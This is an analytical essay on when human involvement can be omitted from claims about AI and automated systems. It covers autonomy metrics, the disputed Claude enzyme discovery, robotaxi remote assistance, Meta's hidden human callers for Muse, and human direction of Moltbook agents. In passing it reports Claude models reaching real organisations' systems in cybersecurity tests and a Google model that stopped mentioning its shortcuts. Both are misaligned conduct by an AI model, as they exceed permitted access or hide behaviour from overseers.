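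Suppose the tool recommends release for 60 of the 100 defendants in each of two groups, so the gap between the groups is zero. If the judge follows every release recommendation for one group but overrules a quarter of them for the other, the judge releases 60 people from the first group and 45 from the second. The guarantee has failed, although the software did exactly what its developers promised. If the judge had overruled a quarter in both groups, the gap would have stayed at zero, so the developers can't predict the error without studying the judge.

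People fall into the portability trap when they move a solution to a setting where others will use it differently. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity. People fall into the formalism trap when they replace a disputed concept with a formula. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, so a formula that covers only outcomes can't distinguish the two firings.

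The ripple effect trap is overlooking how people change once the technology is in use. A judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion by a private company. The trap resembles the substitution myth that Bradshaw and colleagues criticised. Finally, developers fall into the solutionism trap when they start from a technology without asking whether the problem needs one.

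The argument is strongest for standards that only a whole sociotechnical system can meet, such as fairness in pretrial release or safety on a public road. It is weaker when the claim is about the artefact itself. Whether a model can find a security flaw in a given program, for example, doesn't depend on how a judge behaves. Selbst and colleagues also accept that including everybody would destroy the benefit of abstraction. They recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, then telling readers which parts the analysis covered.

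### Is agency in the machine at all?

Timaite and Castelle object more radically. They argue that people ascribe agency to each other and to things during social interaction, so it is not a property that a machine has more or less of. They borrow two dimensions of agency from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame someone for an action, recognise a right to do it, or expect it as a duty.

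They ask whether you would give an AI agent a gift and expect it to give something in return. If that sounds absurd, the software lacks something people normally take for granted in an agent. Their account also explains why users disagree about whether software is an agent. After one experiment they cite, some participants described a chatbot as an agent and others did not.

This is a useful way to think about accountability, since measuring a model can't establish who should answer for it. But thinking this way can't replace measuring what the model does. The Claude models that reached real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests did so whether or not anyone regarded them as agents.

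Timaite and Castelle also accuse researchers who study deception in AI of assuming the agency they claim to find, because their prompts tell the model to want something. That is a fair criticism of experiments with such prompts, but it doesn't apply to Google's accidental training run, where nobody asked the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

### The case for testing a machine alone

Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do without help. If expert testers guide it past every obstacle, the result partly measures the experts' skill. Records of everyday use don't show this either, because most people ask for everyday things, and before release there may be no records. A test of hazards also has to allow for the usual supervisors being absent or not paying attention.

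Safety engineers sometimes have an even stronger reason to ignore what particular people do. In a reachability analysis, they work out which states a machine could get into, given a range of possible human behaviour. If none of those states is a collision, the result holds for everyone who stays within that range, so the engineers don't need to know who will be on the road.

However, testing a model alone can underestimate the danger. A criminal can help the model with a step where it gets stuck, so the two together may be more dangerous than the model alone. Hazard testers therefore need to study the model both with and without a determined helper.

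Two measurements from around the start of 2026 show how different the results can look. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped, and compared the two figures in its autonomy study.

| | METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 | Turns in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
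| What it measures | Difficulty of a task, in hours of human work | Elapsed time from when the model starts until it finishes, asks a question or a user interrupts |
| Result | Nearly 5 hours, at a 50 percent success rate | Median about 45 seconds; 99.9th percentile about 42 minutes |
| Part played by people | None during the task | They choose the task, answer questions and interrupt |
| Setting | An idealised test without real consequences | Everyday use, mostly for software engineering |

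The five hours are the time a person would need, and a model may do the same work much faster. It would therefore be meaningless to divide 42 minutes by five hours and conclude that even the most trusting users let Claude use only about a seventh of its ability. Anthropic has released a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If generating output took up the whole of a 42-minute turn, the new mode would cut it to about 17 minutes, even though nobody would be supervising the model more closely.

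The two figures also cover different kinds of tasks. METR looks for the limit of what a model can do, while most users just want something fixed. A Claude Code turn ends when the model asks a question, even if the user answers immediately and the work continues for another hour. A long turn can also end in failure.

In its main text, Anthropic treats the two figures together as a sign that people give models less freedom than they can handle, but in a footnote it disclaims any attempt to draw conclusions from comparing them. The conclusion may still be right. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumping at each new model release, which suggests that models could already do more than people let them. But METR's estimate adds little to that argument. It is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what the model could do by itself, while an employer deciding how often a programmer must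 be available would learn more from the length of the turns.

### Do people matter less as machines need less help?

Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean that people spend less time with the tool. Anthropic later found that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, though that figure doesn't separate the hours when they were paying attention from the hours when it ran alone.

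For some purposes, people matter less. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the start-up's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

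Anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the people at the start-up. The certificate would be just as good if mathematicians had typed in hints for all three days. But an investor who wants to know whether such a system could replace a team of researchers needs to know who designed the search and whether anyone redirected it. People also posed the conjecture, and experts had to read the proof to learn anything from it beyond the fact that it was correct.

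Lean can't check a claim that a machine worked with little guidance, and such a claim led to a dispute in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found enzymes reminiscent of CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing. About 950 software agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Nobody yet knew what the enzymes did.

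Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the CRISPR-like discovery credited to Claude was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to a New York Times story that also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

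If Anthropic's statement is accurate, it rules out two obvious ways the Copenhagen work could have influenced the search. It doesn't rule out the suggested guidance, because biologists could have steered the software agents using their own expertise. The resemblance Mestre points to doesn't prove copying or close guidance either, since two groups that study similar DNA may notice the same thing independently.

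How much people contributed depends on what "high-level direction" means. It could be one instruction to look for unusual enzymes, or include choosing the data, rejecting dull candidates and sending the software agents back for another look. In the same announcement, Anthropic describes its approach as one where AI agents collaborate with people "in every step of the process". That is compatible with light direction, but it doesn't sound like a search that people started and left alone. To find out, an outsider would need the prompts, a record of any changes during the search, and an account of how the staff picked this result from the others.

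When a machine needs less help, the people who used to help it during routine work matter less. The remaining interventions may matter more, since a remote operator who steps in on one trip in a hundred is probably dealing with a difficult one. How much help a machine needs is also a poor guide to its effects on other people, because a delivery robot takes up the same amount of pavement whether or not it ever calls an operator.

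### Finding people who weren't there

Analysts can also make the opposite error and attribute a machine's behaviour to people. Anthropic had this problem when it used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from its API. About 73 percent appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. The researchers validated the classifications and found that Claude was nearly always correct when it detected no human involvement, but sometimes detected involvement where there was none. One difficulty was that a record can contain a person's words without that person directing anything. For example, if a software agent is deciding whether to delete a rude comment, the person who wrote the comment isn't supervising the agent.

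Anthropic therefore expects its figures for human involvement to be too high. That expectation is reasonable for people who appear in the records. But the records omit employees who review the work after it leaves the API, so the true share could be higher or lower than 73 percent.

The same error affects blame. Timaite and Castelle cite experimental research suggesting that when a robot's action causes harm, people are more likely to look for another human to hold accountable. Often there is one, but investigators who stop at the nearest operator may leave a defect in the machine for the next operator. Similarly, if Anthropic's account of the enzyme search is accurate, people who assume that biologists steered it will underestimate what software agents can do in biology, including what they could do for someone with bad intentions.

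### A test for harmless omission

In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) accept that large organisations depend on abstraction, because nobody could do their job if they had to know everything their colleagues know. They call a description a "misabstraction" if it omits critical context and causes problems when people use it in the setting it was made for.

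De Troya and colleagues study a call for bids from the Dutch public employment service, which wanted software to match jobseekers with vacancies. The documents allowed caseworkers to send feedback about the matches, but did not make clear whether the software would show caseworkers why it had made them. They also set no minimum accuracy and described no complaints procedure for jobseekers. Nobody had built the software yet, so any harms are predicted rather than observed. To find such gaps, the researchers ask where in the organisation the omission occurs, what is left out, how the designers' picture of the place of use then differs from the real one, what the product can't do as a result, and what harm or friction may follow.

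An analyst of a running system can test whether it is justified to leave people out by writing the result as f(a, h), where a is what the artefact does and h is what the people around it do. Leaving out h is harmless if the result stays the same, or close enough for the decision at hand, whatever people might plausibly do in the setting where someone will rely on the result. If the result changes more than that, the analyst should include those people or narrow the claim.

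An analysis of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof can leave out the staff when the claim is that the theorem is true, because nothing they did during the run could make a valid proof invalid. METR's estimate can leave people out when it is used as a claim about unaided work, because it assumes no help. Leaving them out is not justified when the estimate is used to forecast what a programmer and Claude will get done together in an afternoon. Nor is it justified to leave the judge out of the fairness guarantee, because one judge's habits can keep 15 more people from one group in jail.

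The hard part is knowing what people might plausibly do. For example, an engineer who has watched delivery robots only among office workers would have to watch them outside a hospital before leaving pedestrians out of a claim about safety there.

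## Who helps robotaxis and phone-calling assistants while they run?

Robotaxi companies pay people to help their cars during trips. Until 2026, outsiders knew little about what these workers do. A US senator's inquiry and a federal investigation have revealed some of it, but outsiders still don't know how often the cars need help. In September 2026, journalists reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had contractors make phone calls that at least one tester believed an AI assistant was making.

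### How a car gets advice

A robotaxi sometimes meets a situation its software can't resolve, such as unusual traffic controls at a busy pickup point. A car from the company Motional then stops and sends a request to a centre in Las Vegas, with a description of the scene and a proposed plan. A worker there approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again before moving and stays where it is if something is in the way.

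Motional was one of seven companies that wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026 to describe their arrangements. Another was Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. In its letter, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), Aurora compares its remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Its assistants work from a common pool and may help a different car every few minutes. A Waymo car can send a request even when its software could confidently carry on, and the software keeps making driving decisions while it waits. The request goes to an available assistant who has passed a test for that kind of task, which may be as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean or may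 involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average, and according to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a person has answered.

In one of Waymo's published videos, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits to take it because a cyclist is about to cross. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space. The assistant then proposes merging back into traffic, and the car does so.

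If nobody answers, an Aurora truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional may send someone to the car if its staff can't solve a problem remotely.

Most of these workers are on call, like Baemin's delivery robot operators, and have no duty to watch a particular vehicle. Zoox is harder to classify because it writes that its remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but also that its workers are not "in the loop" until a car signals for help. The same people may therefore be supervisors for part of a shift and remote assistants for the rest.

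### Where advice ends and driving begins

The industry distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who controls the vehicle from moment to moment. In remote assistance, the car's software steers, brakes and accelerates throughout, while in remote driving a person does so over a video link, as the pilots of DoorDash and Coco's delivery robots do at busy intersections.

If a remote driver sees a pedestrian late, the car brakes late, whereas a late answer from a remote assistant usually just keeps a stopped car waiting longer.

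Of the seven companies, only Tesla reported letting its workers drive the cars remotely. They can take control when a car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it. The workers can also change a car's path or move it a short distance forward or back.

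Waymo writes that it has never used remote driving, but it has developed a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker could prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### What the companies would not tell the senator

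Senator Edward J. Markey sent the seven companies 14 questions on 3 February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's account of the findings, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often workers step in.

Markey had asked how often sessions occur and what proportion of them lead to human input that changes the car's plan. Waymo withheld both figures as trade secrets. It also objected that the raw number of requests is not material, since the software resolves most of them itself. This is a fair objection to publishing that number alone, but the proportion Markey asked for would have addressed it.

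May Mobility, which works with transit authorities, argued that its figures could mislead because companies measure sessions differently. Those differences are a reason for a regulator to define a common measure. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, while Tesla did not answer the question and referred generally to trade secrets. Zoox also gave no figure in its letter.

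Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 only about 6 percent were. The software has evidently improved at getting around obstacles, but the share doesn't measure how busy the workers are. They could have handled the same number of requests in both years if other problems replaced the obstacles.

Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said there were none. Aurora and May Mobility replied that their assistants don't control the vehicle, which leaves open whether bad advice ever contributed to an incident. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential.

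The companies disclosed more about delay, the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the worker. Some of the figures below come from later correspondence with Markey's staff.

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | Usually 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Waymo | Median 150 for US centres, 250 for centres abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to worker, 80 in the other direction |
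| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure |

Markey's office treats this spread as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Signals from Waymo's overseas centres take an extra 100 milliseconds, in which a car going 30 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres. If a worker takes five seconds to look at the scene and reply, the car could travel 67 metres. For remote assistance, the worker's response time therefore matters much more than the connection delay. Tesla's is probably the most important missing figure, because its workers may drive the cars.

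About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences, and Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. No other company in the inquiry employs assistants abroad. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US driving test. Waymo replies that these workers never drive the cars and that a US team handles the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions.

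### What 70 assistants can do in a week

On the day it answered Markey, Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time. Its 3,000 cars then provided more than 400,000 rides and drove more than 4 million miles each week. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* called the staffing number an important clue to how often the cars request help.

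The arithmetic is simple:

- 3,000 cars ÷ 70 assistants = about 43 cars per assistant
- 70 assistants × 168 hours × 60 minutes = 705,600 staffed minutes per week
- 705,600 minutes ÷ 400,000 rides = about 1.8 staffed minutes per ride

The 43 includes cars that are parked or charging. If the cars averaged 20 miles per hour, 4 million miles would take 200,000 hours, so about 1,200 cars would be moving at any moment, or 17 per assistant. If Waymo's figures are right, its service can't depend on a hidden driver for every car.

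The 1.8 minutes is the most help a ride could get on average, provided that each assistant deals with one car at a time. The number of requests can't be calculated from this figure because Waymo hasn't published how long a request takes. The staff could handle about ten requests per ride if each took ten seconds of a worker's time, but only about one request for every three rides if each took five minutes.

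Both calculations assume that the assistants are never idle, but some of them have to be free when a request arrives for the cars to get answers within seconds. If the assistants were busy a fifth of the time, the results would fall to about two requests per ride and one request in 14 rides. The 70 also include the team that handles collisions, police and towing, so there is less time for routine advice. But requests that the software resolves before anyone looks at them take almost no staff time, so there could be a great many of those.

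Per-ride figures also hide some of the work, because cars may need help when nobody is in them. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to regulators' data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Waymo has grown since February. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) describes a plan to expand the fleet five-fold by the end of 2027, which implies about 4,000 cars in October 2026. Hubbard reports about 357,000 rides a week in September in California alone. If the total has reached 500,000 a week and 70 assistants are still on duty, there would be 1.4 staffed minutes per ride. Keeping the February level would take about 88 assistants. A current staffing figure would help outsiders judge Waymo's claim that its cars request help less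 often per mile than before. At 43 cars per assistant, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 465 assistants on duty at once.

### Wrong advice about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

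After stopping, the Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody crashed. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four before the assistant answered and one behind the Waymo.

Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It attributes this assurance to all seven companies, but Tesla's letter does not include it. Tesla instead lists limits on speed and acceleration, and checks the car makes before accepting a command.

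The Austin case refutes the broadest form of the assurance, but in places Waymo made a narrower claim, that it designs its software to refuse unsafe path suggestions. If an assistant draws a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. In Austin, the assistant instead supplied a fact, which the car had requested because its software was uncertain. The software could still check the lane for objects, but that check could not establish whether the law required the car to wait.

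Waymo probably isn't the only company with this weakness. Zoox promised that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". It can keep that promise only when the car's software can reliably assess the situation without depending on the worker. Designers could add protection by having the car send its question to a second worker, or by keeping it stopped whenever its own evidence for a school bus is strong. Either change would make some cars wait unnecessarily.

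The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The order of events suggests that the "No" led the car to move, but investigators would have to establish what the software would have done after a "Yes". Investigators also haven't explained the assistant's mistake. The image may have been unclear, or the assistant may have misread it. The assistant may also have felt rushed, since Waymo measures its assistants on speed as well as correctness. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The assistant was in Michigan, which Markey's office doesn't mention, so the case is not evidence against Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

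Waymo had already tried to fix its problem with school buses by changing the software. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the wrong answer in Austin.

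In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, though it has not published the total. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March. Police don't cite every violation, so this doesn't show that the incidents have stopped. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another case in Austin on 25 March.

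NHTSA now has to find out what caused the later incidents. If remote assistants' answers caused some of them, better software for recognising buses would not have fully solved the problem. But the public accounts describe a wrong answer in only one case, so it is too early to blame remote assistance for the rest.

Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses. School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that estimated about 39.3 million violations. To compare Waymo with human drivers, a researcher would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered.

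### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has strong evidence that its service causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. It reported in its letter to Markey that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers were in the same areas.

The school bus case would not appear in these statistics because nobody crashed, so it doesn't contradict this record. A company can have an excellent crash record while its cars break a law meant to protect children, and regulators need to measure both.

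Waymo's safety record reflects the whole system of people and software, since the cars had remote assistants available throughout. An analysis of whether a ride is safe can leave the assistants out if Waymo keeps up the same level of help, but the record doesn't show how safe the software would be with far fewer assistants.

Remote assistants probably do little to avoid collisions at the last moment, because Waymo leaves braking and evasive manoeuvres to the software. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child got up and walked to the kerb. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour when it braked. A remote assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed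 the car to the side of the road. An analysis that ended at impact would have left the assistant out.

### The people who made Muse's phone calls

Meta's personal assistant Muse is a software agent that sends emails, shops and books travel for its users. In September 2026, Meta's executives announced a wider test of a new feature that lets users ask Muse to phone US businesses, for example to book a haircut or check whether a shop has something in stock.

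Meta also told its employees about a test in which Muse could hand a request to a trained person who would make the call. Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, reported for Reuters that Meta had switched this on for half of its staff, who could opt out by joining a group. This evidence is about an internal test and does not show that contractors made calls for the public.

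Meta had a practical reason to use human callers, since some businesses hung up on the software. One employee said this had happened repeatedly when he asked Muse to call his insurance company. A vice president wrote that some tests indicated human callers could raise the success rate to between 95 and 98 percent. She said the software's own rate was lower but did not give it. If Meta had advertised the higher figure as Muse's success rate, customers would have learned how well the software and human callers worked together, but very little about the AI.

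The employees' main concern was privacy. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes a post about a tester who shared information assuming that only the AI would handle it, and learned only after the call that a person had made it. Meta replied that the contractors had received a lot of training in keeping data safe, but one employee objected that training is not a security mechanism. Meta had also promoted Muse by promising to isolate each user's sessions on a separate virtual machine. This isolation protects data from other users' software but can't stop a contractor from repeating what they have read.

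Another employee had asked Muse to negotiate a bill with an internet provider. The transcript showed that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call. The vice president apologised and promised that the contractor would not work on any Meta project again. She conceded that starting the test without proper disclosure "was a miss", and said Meta had temporarily withdrawn the feature.

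Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that the response from employees had been "overwhelmingly positive". The posts that the journalists quote are mostly critical, but reporters tend to pick out complaints, so a few posts don't show what most employees thought. Roberts said Meta ran the test to get feedback before a public release, and would launch the feature only with proper disclosures. The test did reveal the problem before the human callers reached the public, which supports what he said about its purpose but doesn't excuse failing to tell the testers.

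Meta had tried something similar about ten years earlier with M, an assistant in its Messenger app. Media reports later estimated that people had carried out around 70 percent of M's tasks.

### Who knows, and what the helper may do

Robotaxi companies have publicly acknowledged their remote assistants for years. Aurora has discussed them since 2019, and Waymo published an explanation with videos in 2024. Markey's office still describes them as largely unknown to the public, which can also be true because few passengers read a company's safety reports. None of the senator's 14 questions asked whether passengers learn that someone has advised their car during a trip. A tester of Muse did not know that it used human callers until one had made a call.

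Robotaxi passengers and Muse users need this information at different times. A passenger who finds out about remote assistance after a ride has usually lost little, because the assistant's job was to help the car get through traffic. Motional's assistants can't see or hear inside the cabin, and Zoox's have no access to riders' personal information. A Muse user needs to know before the call, when deciding what to disclose, because the caller may need details that the user would rather keep from a stranger.

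The workers also differ in how much they control. A robotaxi assistant typically supplies one fact or suggestion, and the software does the driving. The Muse contractors took over the entire conversation. Meta's software could produce a transcript for the user, but by then the internet provider's representative had already heard the racist remark.

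## How much of what software agents did on Moltbook was directed by people?

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a discussion forum similar to Reddit where software agents write the posts and people may only read them. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model tools, a memory and a schedule. Within days, accounts were claiming to be conscious, founding a religion named Crustafarianism and declaring hostility to humanity. The posts made news around the world, and some observers cited them as evidence of emerging machine intelligence.

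Some researchers also treated the posts as the software's own conversation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, sorted about 106,000 post titles into themes such as identity and consciousness. They interpret the posts as if the software had beliefs and desires, which does not commit them to saying it is conscious. But in their description of how the forum works, people only watch.

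At the end of January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. It showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the forum's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Most of those agents were inactive, so the average doesn't show how many active agents each account ran. For *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), Luo, Zhang and colleagues collected the forum's public records on 2 February and found that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million agents had ever posted. Wiz's discovery weakens the claim that more than a million machines were talking to each other, but it doesn't show who decided what the active ones wrote.

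### How an owner directs a software agent

Researchers usually call the person who sets up a software agent its owner. The owner can direct the agent through text files that OpenClaw passes to the language model. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and values, HEARTBEAT.md lists what to do each time it runs on schedule, and MEMORY.md carries information from one session to the next. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) concludes that owners use these files to determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up.

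An owner can also directly prompt the software agent at any time, for example to write a post about consciousness, or bypass the agent and post through its account. Moltbook has a test to keep people out, but 10a Labs points out that a person can solve it by hand or have a language model solve it.

OpenClaw's developers and Moltbook's designers also wrote instructions for software agents. In OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, which *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints, the developers tell the model that it is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". Moltbook's designers suggested starting a discussion about life as an AI, or sharing something "you helped your human with today". A software agent might therefore write about its inner life even if its owner never edited the files.

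Outsiders can see very little of how people directed software agents on Moltbook. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the relevant files are on the owners' private machines and cannot be accessed from Moltbook. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several accounts and that some posts may come from people imitating software agents.

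### A test based on timing

In February 2026, a researcher tried to detect human prompting from when accounts posted. The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a scheduled check in which the software agent reads the forum and decides whether to post. Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between checks. Without human prompting, a software agent should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas people send prompts whenever they have time or an idea.

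The researcher measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean:

- Gaps of 3.8, 4.2, 4.1 and 3.9 hours have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the coefficient is 0.16 ÷ 4.0 = 0.04.
- Gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 15 and 0.5 hours also have a mean of 4.0, but their standard deviation is about 6.35, so the coefficient is 6.35 ÷ 4.0 = 1.6.

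The researcher classed accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. The data covered fourteen days and included 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts. The researcher calculated the coefficient from posts alone, and only for accounts with at least five.

| Result | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all accounts |
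|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

10a Labs cites this work as estimating that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence. This summary is fair only if "active" means having written at least five posts. The method leaves out more than four-fifths of the accounts.

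### Where the famous posts came from

The researcher also looked for the origins of six phenomena that had attracted attention, by finding the first post or comment containing certain keywords and checking the timing of the account that posted it.

| Phenomenon | Timing of the first account |
|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular |
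| Anti-human manifestos | Unclear (0.88) |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts to classify |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify |

According to the study's summary, four of the six came from irregular accounts, but its detailed results support this for only three. The study attributes "my human" to Moltbook's instructions, which contained the phrase.

None of the six viral stories began with an account that clearly posted on a regular schedule, and the researcher concludes that the stories were overwhelmingly the work of people. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only four of the accounts that started them had enough posts to classify, and only 15.3 percent of all classified accounts were regular. Four classified accounts picked at random would have about a 51 percent chance (0.847⁴) of including no regular ones.

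The first account to use a keyword didn't necessarily start the trend. One of the keywords for consciousness was "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. There is no evidence that this post inspired the 9,955 later ones. Software agents that had all received the same default file could have taken up the subject independently.

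The researcher also relies on style, regarding absurd humour as a hallmark of human writing and citing the line "63 Prophet seats remain" from the founding post of Crustafarianism. But language models can easily write jokes like this, especially if someone has asked for a funny religion.

Later data offers better evidence that a few accounts can make a forum seem to have a collective opinion. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) studied posts from April and May 2026. They counted a post as a strong identity claim if it spoke for AI agents as a group and did at least two of three things: describe a shared situation, contrast the group with others such as AI companies, or say what its members are owed or threatened by. Only 26 of the 227 authors in their sample made such a claim, and two authors made 44 percent of them. The exact shares are uncertain because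 a second language model confirmed only 19 of 50 claims that the first had identified. Cha and Kim also can't tell whether the busiest authors had unusual prompts or training, or rule out that they were people.

### The 44-hour shutdown

After Wiz's discovery, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours. When it returned on 3 February, it had cancelled every software agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The researcher used this as a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researcher's control changes conditions in a way that helps to test an idea. Of the accounts that came back early, 87.7 percent were classed as human-influenced using the timing measure, compared with a baseline of 36.9 percent.

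That baseline differs from the headline figure of 54.8 percent because it comes from an earlier version of the analysis. The earlier version covered ten days, required only three posts per account, and found 2,877 of 7,807 accounts to be irregular. Using the later figure as the baseline reduces the difference from about 51 percentage points to 33.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown makes an account's timing irregular. Suppose a software agent posts every four hours, but the shutdown forces one gap of 44 hours among 19 normal ones. The mean gap is 6 hours and the standard deviation about 8.7, so the coefficient of variation is 1.45 and the account counts as human-influenced. The description of the method covers removing gaps of less than a second but not the gap caused by the shutdown. If the researcher left it in, many accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown would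 appear to be prompted by people, whether or not they were.

After the keys were cancelled, even the most independent software agent needed a person to reconnect it, so a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention but not that the owner was dictating posts. Anti-human content fell from 0.43 percent of posts before the shutdown to 0.14 percent afterwards. A drop would be expected if people had been pushing that content, but interest in the subject might also have faded by itself.

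### Irregular software and punctual people

Timing can be irregular without any human prompting. A software agent decides at each heartbeat whether to post. If it posts at random on one heartbeat in four, its coefficient of variation will tend towards √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87, which is in the unclear range. Some such accounts with only a few posts will score above 1.0 by chance. If the agent runs on a laptop that goes to sleep, its timing would be more irregular still.

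Wilson and colleagues found other causes of gaps in the public record when they ran thirteen software agents on a common schedule. Moltbook makes a post visible only after the agent solves a garbled arithmetic problem, so a failed attempt leaves a gap. Limits on how often an account may post also caused gaps, and the researchers sometimes had to restart sessions by hand.

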